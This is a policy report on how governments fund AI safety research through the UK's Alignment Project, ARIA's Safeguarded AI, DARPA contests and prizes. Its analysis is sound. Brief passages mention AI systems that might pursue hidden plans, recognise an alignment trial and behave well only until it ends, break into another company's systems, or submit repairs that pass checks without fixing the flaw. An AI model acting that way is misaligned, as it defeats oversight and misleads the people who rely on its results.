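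Recipients can't spend the grant on lobbying, but they can use it to publish research, answer government consultations and give evidence to Parliament. DSIT can stop paying if a recipient's employee "brings the Authority into disrepute". That phrase is vague enough to make a small group hesitate to criticise the department that funds it.

### What the money paid for

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received funding for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. A separate component tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it. The project would also need to show that the messages between the two parts reflect how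 the system really reaches its conclusions.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are using mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to behave as the designer wants. Part of their project concerns memory. Developers can make an AI system forget things, which no employer can do to a worker. A system that forgets each task might be less able to carry out a long secret plan, but it would be less useful for long projects.

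At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's values during training. Many sets of values can perform equally well on the training data, and with today's optimisers it is hard to predict which one training will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict where training will probably end and steer it towards safer results. They still have to test whether it works at a meaningful scale.

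Other Stanford projects are also theoretical. Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a team led by John Duchi is studying what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

None of these projects has an obvious customer, and a venture fund would probably refuse them all. Theoretical machine learning also scored poorly in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. AISI is therefore funding work that others tend to neglect, though the work may not succeed. Projects generally last six months to two years, so some announced in February 2026 may not finish until 2028.

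### The coalition

The UK government does not pay for all of this itself. Its partners fall roughly into four groups.

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Public bodies and research organisations | Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA |
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
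| Investors | Halcyon, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. The February announcements do not include the amount that came from taxpayers, so counting the whole sum as public money would be a mistake.

A shared fund partly solves the problem of developers each waiting for someone else to pay for safety research. Several developers can contribute to research that all of them can use, provided the researchers publish it. The fund also gives outsiders some say in how the money is spent, which they wouldn't have if each developer funded its own projects.

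### Whether developers influence the choice

OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, since shortlisted teams had to submit their full proposals by October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Anthropic, however, was a partner from the start.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A developer that funds the programme might therefore be able to choose which approved projects its money supports.

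OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each. Suppose the panel has ranked all the good proposals and the other funders can afford the first 48. If OpenAI pays for numbers 49 to 60, it adds projects without changing the panel's order. But if it can choose freely, it might skip number 49, a study of how developers could conceal dangerous behaviour, and pay for number 61 instead. The other funders could move their own money to number 49, but they would then have to drop another project. Publishing the panel's rankings and who paid for each project would show whether any funder had departed from the panel's order.

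Developers could also influence the programme without rejecting any proposals. Researchers who hope to work at OpenAI or need access to its models may avoid proposals that would embarrass it. The two research questions also suit developers fairly well, because they focus on technical solutions that developers can adopt and leave little room for studies of whether to build such systems at all. But AISI had its own reasons to choose these questions, and they are what one would expect from a fund for alignment research.

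The programme's advisers, who AISI says guide its direction and research focus, also have ties to possible beneficiaries. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, another adviser is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, received a grant. The selection rules give advisers no role in choosing projects, and AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest at every stage. In a field this small, a board with no such ties would probably lack expertise. Still, AISI should say what Bengio's role was when it considered LawZero's proposal.

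AISI also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contribution pays for outside research, so AISI's testers would keep their jobs if OpenAI withdrew it. But AISI would lose much of the funding for its main grant programme, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### The promised venture investment

At the launch, the government listed grants, computing and investment from private funders as the three kinds of support. AISI told applicants that the investment would follow the standard venture model and that details such as the timing of offers would come later.

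By February 2026 the programme was placing less emphasis on venture capital. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it as combining grants, computing and mentoring, without mentioning venture capital. AISI's announcement mentions no investment in any of the 60 projects. The programme's page still offered venture capital in August, so the government had not formally dropped the idea, and investors may have made private deals.

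It would be unsurprising if few or no investments followed. A fund can't buy shares in a professor's theory of AI memory, and the start-ups that do exist can approach Halcyon or the Safe AI Fund directly. If one of these funds did invest in a grantee, it might have done so without the programme.

### AISI's two smaller programmes

AISI's first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research on what happens when hospitals, banks, transport systems and other institutions come to depend on AI. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, covered a wider range of security problems, including misuse and attacks on safeguards.

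| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect society and infrastructure | Solve specific AI security problems | Keep AI systems under control and aligned |
| Award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applicants | Universities, nonprofits and businesses | Universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies |

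AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the Systemic Safety Grants attracted over 300 applications and funded 20. The grants total at most £4 million, about as much as nine average awards from the Alignment Project. One team is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, as other industries do. Others are studying the use of language models in hospitals, AI in high-hazard workplaces, and agents that control a computer's operating system.

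The selection process was almost the reverse of the Alignment Project's. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Outside experts therefore saw far more of the applications, but AISI could choose freely among those they liked. This seems better for finding unusual ideas, although it needs many more reviewers.

The Challenge Fund was designed to be quick. AISI's *Grants* gives a timetable of two to four weeks for the first decision, about two weeks to improve the proposal and up to four more weeks for the final decision. The fund also tested directly for additionality by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an obvious reason to claim this, so AISI would have to check by asking what other funding they had applied for and what they would do if refused.

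### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, it said that applications for the next round would open that summer. This statement was still on its website in March. By August, AISI was saying on the programme's page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It did not give a reason or name a replacement in the notice.

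AISI may have committed the full £27 million to the first projects, in which case a second round would have needed new contributions from the government or its partners. AISI may also have changed its priorities or wanted to see some results first. Nothing in the notice makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

Public budgets make such interruptions more likely. Under DSIT's agreement, payment depends on Treasury approval, and recipients must return unspent money on request at the end of the financial year in March. AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months. A four-month project starting in late November would finish around the end of the financial year, though AISI does not give this as its reason. Four months is barely enough time to hire someone and too short to finish difficult research.

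AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) also suggested that more money might follow, as it included a question about how to get funding in a second phase. AISI later encouraged unsuccessful first-phase applicants to apply to the Alignment Project, but a researcher who studies AI in hospitals can't easily turn that work into a project on controlling misaligned systems.

The lack of a second round matters most to people who had planned for one. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. The 41 shortlisted teams that received no funding were probably the best prepared to do so, because they had already spent weeks improving their proposals with AISI's staff.

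Existing recipients can also face a gap in funding between rounds. The first round took almost seven months from opening to public announcement. If AISI opened a new programme in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would announce the awards in late July, five months after a one-year project that began in March 2026 had run out of money. To keep a researcher who costs £6,000 a month, the group would need £30,000 from another source. A researcher with an offer from a frontier developer may leave before the group knows whether it can raise the money.

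Private funding can disappear too, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund was far more abrupt than a cancelled round. But a government can reduce the damage from a cancelled round fairly cheaply. AISI could promise a date for the next decision only once it has the money, and offer successful projects a small extension while they apply elsewhere. It could also keep a list of good proposals it couldn't afford. Such a list can be useful when money arrives late, as OpenAI's did, because the money can go to projects that experts have already reviewed, without another call for applications.

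## Directed research programmes and public safety funding in other countries

AISI's Alignment Project published research questions and let researchers propose ways to answer them. In a directed research programme, an expert instead picks one ambitious technical goal and funds the combination of teams that seems most likely to reach it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is the best-known user of this model. The UK adapted it for its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million.

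### One person with a budget and a deadline

ARIA typically hires programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*. Directors set the technical goals, choose teams, redirect the work as they learn more and cut projects that aren't going well. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, worked under the same system at DARPA and says a time limit "forces you to be decisive".

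Most public funders rarely intervene after awarding a grant, as Goldstein and Kearney (2020) point out in *Know when to fold 'em*, their study of the US energy research agency ARPA-E. The agency's staff, by contrast, can expand, shrink or abandon a project. The law requires ARPA-E's programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the US National Academies.

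Stopping projects early can save a lot of money. Suppose a director funds ten projects at £1 million a year each for two years. If six look hopeless after the first year, stopping them saves £6 million of the £20 million total, which is enough to raise the other four projects' second-year budgets to two and a half times what was planned. But the director may be wrong about some of the six, and the researchers on all six lose their funding halfway through.

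The director also has much more say over who gets the money. ARIA (2024) asks applicants for a short paper and then a full proposal, which the director and at least three other experts review. The reviewers score proposals but can't pass or reject them. The director then chooses a set of projects and defends it at an internal meeting, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

Letting a director choose can change which proposals win. If reviewers' scores are averaged, a proposal that four reviewers each rate 7 out of 10 beats one that gets two 10s and two 3s, which averages 6.5. Critics of ordinary peer review say it favours the first kind of proposal and so misses unusual ideas. A director can choose the second if the two reviewers who rated it highly have the better arguments.

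A director can also spread the risk by funding proposals that depend on different theories. If five proposals all depend on the same theory, and it has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 30 per cent. Five unrelated proposals, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one success, although each looks worse on its own.

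The director may favour a theory that doesn't work. ARIA's internal meeting is meant to catch weak choices, and directors must stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. Ministers can't overrule them, because ARIA's agreement with the government gives it "total autonomy over research and project choice", according to PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed*.

### What a mathematical guarantee would look like

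The computer scientist David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped to give AI the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In ARIA's 2024 launch statement, its chief executive at the time, Ilan Gur, gave an economic reason for the programme, saying that people would only get the benefits of AI if they could verify and rely on what it produced.

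Such a guarantee needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how something like a power grid behaves
- a specification, which defines what must not happen and how small its probability has to be
- a certificate, which is evidence that the AI's plan meets the specification

For example, an AI system might control a power grid, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. One kind of certificate is a rule that gives every possible state of the grid a number, V. The number can never be negative, and it must be at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. From every state, the AI's next action must also leave V the same or lower on average. It then follows that

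P(blackout) ≤ V(starting state)

If V starts at 0.001, the chance of ever having a blackout is at most 0.1 per cent. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game until reaching £1,000 or going broke has at most a one in a thousand chance of reaching £1,000. Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham has an ARIA grant to develop such certificates for more complicated requirements.

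A suitable certificate V for a national grid could be extremely hard to find, but checking one is much easier. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, proposes using AI to search for the certificate and a small, trusted program to check it. People would not have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a false certificate.

However, the certificate applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that power lines sag in hot weather, the proof would still be valid, but the real grid could fail. Ammann's plan partly deals with this by comparing the model with the real grid's behaviour and bringing in a backup controller if the two diverge. The approach also needs a precise definition of harm, which seems possible for a power grid but much harder for a chatbot that advises millions of people about their lives.

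### Where the £59 million went

ARIA divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The table mostly uses the sums in ARIA's calls for proposals, including copies in Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The two sums for the original applications come from an unofficial repost by Funds for Companies. Every row shows money for outside teams and excludes the pay of the officials who run the programme.

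| Part | Money | Recipients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for the tools | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | 22 projects | Some still active in September 2026 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 teams expected | Under way |
| Social and legal questions | Included in the £59 million | Six teams | Fully funded by May 2026 |
| Machine learning | £18 million | One nonprofit, to be chosen | Cancelled; money moved to the tools |
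| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Nine teams | Allowed to finish |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | To be chosen | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity applications | £22 million | Eight projects | Funded; call for more teams open in December 2026 |

Excluding the cancelled second phase and including the £18 million moved to the tools, these sums come to about £63 million. ARIA still gives the total as £59 million, so either some parts cost less than planned or it has found a little more money.

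Most of the theory money went to British universities, but ARIA also funded researchers in Pisa and Tallinn, a company and two independent researchers. The funded work is very abstract. Much of it uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, because Ammann wants one language that can describe electronic circuits, weather systems and neural networks. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, which could mean they had finished or ARIA had stopped them.

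The nine application teams were to develop mathematical and computational methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

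The software teams had contracts of 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. This gives the director a planned point to stop funding, and is fairer to researchers than the short notice in DSIT's standard agreement because they know from the start when their funding might end.

### How ARIA cancelled its largest award

The £18 million for machine learning would have gone to a single nonprofit, which would have adapted frontier AI models to work with the programme's tools. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 until the end of 2027.

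Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could do that. They called the chief executive, who agreed, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

Dalrymple's reason was that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help, so the £18 million would have added little.

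ARIA's decision to fund none of the applicants was impressive for a public funder. A committee whose job was to rank the applications would probably have given the money to whoever came first. But the decision also relied on an uncertain forecast, and it meant giving up a nonprofit that would have had to meet strict standards of governance and security and would have been a centre of expertise outside the frontier developers. ARIA now depends more on those developers' models. The applicants had also spent months preparing for the competition.

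ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The original plan assumed that dangerous general models might not become openly available, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper is very useful if it is the only way to reach a powerful model, but much less useful if people can get a similar model elsewhere. Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree on using gatekeepers in time.

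Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme after almost three years in charge. Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the beginning, took over as director.

### From controlling AI to protecting software

The new applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA wants teams to use AI for formal verification, which means proving that important software does only what its designers intended. An attacker normally looks for an input that makes a program do something unexpected. If the designers have proved that no such input exists, this kind of attack cannot work.

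Proving that software is correct has always been difficult because it takes so much work. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), notes that researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. That is fewer than 350 lines per person per year. AI could make this much faster. In one large test, language models wrote programs together with proofs of their correctness in 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, but only 27 per cent in another.

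The new projects run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying software, and then a "red team" spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target, which ARIA's programme team has to approve. The red team must come from a different organisation than the builders, and ARIA pays for it under a service contract instead of a research grant.

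One suggested target is SSH, the software administrators use to log into servers. A single bug in it can give attackers full control of millions of machines. A team could first verify the part that receives messages and checks who is logging in, and later attempt a complete replacement. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the eight projects it chose range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

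The average award is £2.75 million. ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. Over seven cycles this would be up to £1.4 million, about half of the award. A university grant that mostly paid for salaries would therefore have been a poor fit.

ARIA requires all specifications and proofs to be public, because people can't trust a proof they aren't allowed to check. Teams keep ownership of the software, but if a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy it a year after the project ends, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or make the team release it. These terms benefit the public more than DSIT's, which do not require publication.

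The change makes Safeguarded AI less of an AI safety programme, though. The original plan was to limit what powerful AI systems could do, while most of the new work protects other software from attack. The two goals overlap, since better isolation might have helped stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But verified software would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, nor would it stop most cybercrime. ARIA cites estimates that pure software attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, with the rest involving things like phishing.

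It is also unclear how much difference the money will make. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the main cryptographic code behind the messaging app Signal in four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). DeepMind said such work would usually take expert teams years. Its AI agents wrote more than six million lines of proof. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that the faulty versions were insecure.

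This is the same kind of progress that led Dalrymple to cancel the machine learning award. If a frontier developer can verify Signal in a month, ARIA has to explain why it should pay small teams to verify similar software for a year. The best answer is that DeepMind chooses its own targets and may never verify an unglamorous program used by a water company. ARIA's teams can also adopt the new methods, since they choose a new target every eight weeks. Before each cycle, ARIA should ask whether an AI company is likely to verify the target anyway.

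In December 2026 ARIA was still accepting proposals for more teams and reviewing them each quarter, although it warned that it might choose nobody in a given quarter. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the cybersecurity projects end a month earlier. A team that started in April 2027 would therefore have at most eight months.

### What DARPA's programmes show

ARIA's confidence in formal verification comes largely from a DARPA programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Fisher led. It aimed to remove the bugs that let hackers take over vehicles. DARPA's teams built verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles and had experts attack them. The verified components withstood the attacks, even in a manned helicopter.

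This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but weaker evidence that anyone will use it. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that, about a decade later, DARPA was still pressing the US military to adopt its secure software tools. A programme director can pay for a demonstration, but usually can't make anyone replace their existing software. ARIA has tried to learn from this by judging applicants partly on how they would get their software into use.

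HACMS dealt with ordinary software, but DARPA has also worked on AI models. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, for example, aimed to develop defences against images and other inputs designed to fool a model. Such defences are harder to prove correct than ordinary software, because nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image.

DARPA's newer Intrinsic Market Resilience programme shows how the agency sets milestones. It isn't about AI safety either, but its method is close to ARIA's. Teams will build tools that find weaknesses in the rules of financial and energy markets, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*.

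DARPA first paid for a small study to see whether the idea was plausible. Researchers modelled about a tenth of the Nasdaq stock exchange's order processing. They used a program to try to prove that the exchange's order book contains only orders that can be carried out, but it found counterexamples. The researchers then changed one rule about an unusual type of order and proved that the repaired model no longer had the problem.

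The full programme lasts 32 months and has three phases. In the first, the tools must find either a proof or a counterexample for 70 per cent of the claims they examine. The target rises to 80 per cent in the second phase and 95 per cent in the third.

Teams could meet a target like this by picking easy claims. DARPA makes that harder by letting them choose their own market only in the first phase and by having someone else do the evaluation. Many AI safety projects would struggle to set a comparable target. A director can count how many claims a tool has proved, but there is no obvious way to express progress towards understanding why models deceive people as a percentage. This funding model may therefore favour problems that are easy to measure.

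### Grants, institutes and purchases in other countries

The US National Science Foundation took a more traditional approach. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme partly funded by Coefficient Giving. The programme funded research on how to make systems that contain machine learning safe with a high degree of confidence, including in situations unlike those in their training data. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. The programme's aim was similar to ARIA's, but each team pursued its own project, and no director could combine the projects into a single system.

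In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Plans of this kind don't include funding, so Congress has to provide the money or the agencies have to take it from something else. AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, appears to be at least a partial response to the plan, but its one-year awards are short for research this difficult.

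Canada, which also supports the Alignment Project, announced its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the money is for government research, and part is for outside researchers, whom the research organisation CIFAR selects and funds. Funding both is useful because a government needs its own experts to judge models, while outside researchers can more easily criticise the government.

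The European Union mainly needs technical help with supervising the most capable models, a job its AI Act gives to officials. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of this help, including tests for biological and cyber dangers and for loss of control. The Commission specified the service in advance, whereas a research grant pays for work that may not succeed. Such contracts can keep a testing company in business, but they probably won't produce a new theory of alignment.

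Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and later made it the country's AI safety institute. The centre also works on subjects such as privacy technology, so only part of the sum should count as AI safety funding.

### When safety becomes security

Governments fund AI safety most readily when they can present it as protection from attack. On 24 October 2026, the UK government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government wanted infrastructure, public services and businesses to be "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites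 after AI models found serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

The £120 million is about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI and more than four times that of the Alignment Project. It goes to AISI itself, and the announcement does not promise any of it to outside researchers. AISI could use some of it for grants or spend all of it on its own staff and computers. Adding it to the money for outside research would make that research look much better funded than it is.

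The focus on security may help this funding survive an election that would end a programme with a less popular purpose, because ministers of almost any party want to protect hospitals and banks. Cyber and biological attacks are also among the most serious dangers of AI. But the focus leaves out research on risks that involve no obvious attacker. A project on whether AI systems should forget each task, like the one that AISI funded, would be much harder to explain in a budget speech than another cyber defence tool, but it might matter more in the long run.

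ARIA's independence protects it from some of this pressure because ministers can't tell it to fund a particular project, but the government still sets its budget. Safeguarded AI moved towards security anyway, because its directors thought the world had changed. So independence from ministers doesn't guarantee that a programme will keep its original purpose.

### Slow contracts and foreign researchers

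ARIA planned to open its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, choose teams by the end of July and start work on 1 September. That schedule is about half as long as the first round of the Alignment Project took to announce its awards. ARIA shortened the process partly by limiting proposals to five pages and refusing to negotiate its funding terms.

DARPA requires every team and subcontractor in its market programme to have a cybersecurity certification before receiving an award. This is reasonable for a military contractor, but a small safety group might have to spend months on paperwork with no promise of a contract.

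Many governments also prefer to fund their own citizens. ARIA's cybersecurity call normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK. ARIA can make exceptions for a uniquely qualified team whose work would benefit the country. ARIA says it aims to build lasting British expertise.

ARIA still faces criticism for sending too much money abroad. Amin and Wichers found in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that US technology companies and venture capital projects had received over £50 million across ARIA's programmes. One company set up its UK arm three weeks before its £6 million project began. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how such awards met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to UK-based teams, and that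 its contracts with foreign organisations bring their skills and some of the benefits to Britain.

The criticism makes more sense for a technology that ARIA hopes will create British companies than for safety research that everyone can use. If a group in Tallinn has a 20 per cent chance of proving an important theorem and a group in Britain has a 10 per cent chance, British people are twice as likely to benefit if the money goes to Tallinn. Britain would get fewer trained researchers from the grant, but if the theorem would help prevent a catastrophe, that loss is probably smaller than the loss from halving the chance of a proof.

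## Prizes and advance purchase promises

Grants and research contracts are push funding, meaning the funder pays for work in advance and loses the money if the research fails. In pull funding, the funder promises to pay for a specified result, so the people attempting the work bear the loss if they fail. Prizes are the best-known kind of pull funding. Another is the advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise purchases of a product if someone develops one that meets set requirements.

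In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney (2026) argues that prizes suit problems where it is hard to predict who will succeed but easy to check whether they have. Grant applicants know things about their own chances that they can't prove to a funder. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed, and people it has never heard of can win.

### When it makes sense to enter

A team that cares only about money should enter a contest when

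p × V + B > C

where p is its chance of winning, V the prize, B the value of everything else it gains by entering and C the cost of taking part.

If a team spends $800,000 to compete for a $5 million prize and has a 10 per cent chance of winning, it will win $500,000 on average, so it needs at least $300,000 of other value to break even. A start-up might get this from customers or investors who notice its result, and a university group from a better reputation. Without this, the team would break even only if the prize were at least $8 million or its chance of winning were at least 16 per cent.

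Ten such teams would spend $8 million between them in pursuit of $5 million. The funder would get more work than it pays for, but the teams may duplicate much of it. If each spends $300,000 building the same test equipment, $2.7 million of the total is wasted. A grantmaker could pay one team to build the equipment and share it, whereas contestants have a reason to keep it from their rivals. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that teams share what they found.

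The team also takes a large risk that the average doesn't show. Nine times out of ten, it spends $800,000 and wins nothing. A large company can afford that loss, but a group with $200,000 in the bank can't, however good its idea.

Organisers can help by paying in stages. They could split the $5 million into $200,000 for each of ten finalists and another $3 million for the winner. A finalist with a 10 per cent chance of winning would still receive $500,000 on average, but a losing finalist would lose $600,000 instead of $800,000. However, the organisers would have to choose finalists based on unfinished work, which brings back some of the guesswork that a prize is supposed to avoid.

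### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA usually pays for research through contracts, but from 2023 to 2025 it ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge with the US health research agency ARPA-H. The contest is the main recent government prize close to AI safety. It used AI to secure ordinary software, which is different from making AI itself safe, since a system that repairs software well could still deceive its users.

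Teams had to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues describe the contest in detail in *SoK* (2026). Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also used the organisers' data and spoke to the other finalists.

DARPA (2024) announced that the semifinal in August 2024 had cut 42 teams to seven, each of which would receive $2 million. Three unscored practice rounds followed, in which both the organisers and the teams found faults in their own systems. The 2025 final lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

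The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. The systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A repair that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Evidence that a flaw is real | 1 to 2 |
| A correct judgement on whether a bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Linking the findings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

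An immediate answer earned full points, and a last-minute one earned half. A team that was right only half the time on a challenge lost 6 per cent of its points for that challenge, and one right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. Repairs earned three times as much as evidence of a flaw because they are more useful to the people who maintain the software.

| Team | Points for repairs | Accuracy penalty | Final score | Prize in the final |
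|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 68.8 | −13.5 | 153.7 | |
| Shellphish | 54.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 | |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 | |
| Lacrosse | 4.9 | −1.1 | 9.6 | |

The seven payments after the semifinal total $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the final. Lacrosse therefore got $2 million despite coming last in the final and scoring almost nothing. This was generous, but it made the contest much less risky for the teams.

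The accuracy penalty cost Theori $1.5 million, because without it Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits. Reliability mattered even more, as Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded good engineering at least as much as new ideas, which seems right for a tool meant for practical use.

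Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). By DARPA's count, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 repaired.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and notes that rewards for reporting a single bug can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison is too favourable because the $152 leaves out the prizes and two years of salaries. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that it covers only the $359,000 spent on computing and AI use, averaged over successful submissions. Several teams also submitted the same flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 different planted flaws gives about $6,600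 each, which is still cheap.

DARPA promised to release all seven systems as open-source software, and published four of them on the day it announced the winner. Anyone can now build on them, which fits the economic case for public funding very well. But the systems were designed for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer maintaining a small program needs something that runs cheaply on one computer. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that get their technology into critical infrastructure software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests plan for adoption from the start, for example with a separate category for systems that use few resources.

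### The UK's Manchester Prize

The UK's Manchester Prize did not fund AI safety in either of the two rounds the government had listed by July 2026. The government plans to award the prize every year for a decade to British-led teams that use AI for the public good. According to *Manchester Prize* (2023), the first round covered energy, the environment and infrastructure, and the second covered clean energy. The first winner, Polaron, got £1 million for AI that speeds up the development of materials for wind turbines and electric vehicle batteries, as the government announced in *British start-up wins £1 million AI prize*.

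"Safety and ethics" was one of five judging criteria in the first round of the Manchester Prize, but a team could satisfy it by building an energy product responsibly. The prize pays teams in stages. Each of the ten finalists in the second round received £100,000 and up to £60,000 of computing before the judges chose a winner, according to the prize's *About Round Two*.

A US bill would have the National Science Foundation run AI contests with prizes of at least $1 million, according to the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The foundation's choice of challenges would determine whether any of this money went to AI safety.

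### Why alignment is hard to reward

A prize needs a winning condition that judges can measure, and entrants can often satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. This happens even with software repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI coding tools on the contest's planted flaws, under easier conditions. People then read the repairs that had passed every automatic check and found that 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped a program from crashing without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did.

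Alignment is much harder to check. *Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* suggested rewarding an advanced system that showed "apparent alignment for at least 3 months", but accepted that this would not prove the system safe. A system that recognised the trial could behave well until the trial ended. A system with no such plan could also pass by luck. For example, one that does something harmful in one situation in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of passing a trial that covers 100,000 situations.

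A large prize attracts more entrants, so more flawed methods pass the test by luck. If 200 teams enter with flawed methods and each has a 2 per cent chance of passing, about four will pass, and the judges may not be able to tell these from a method that works.

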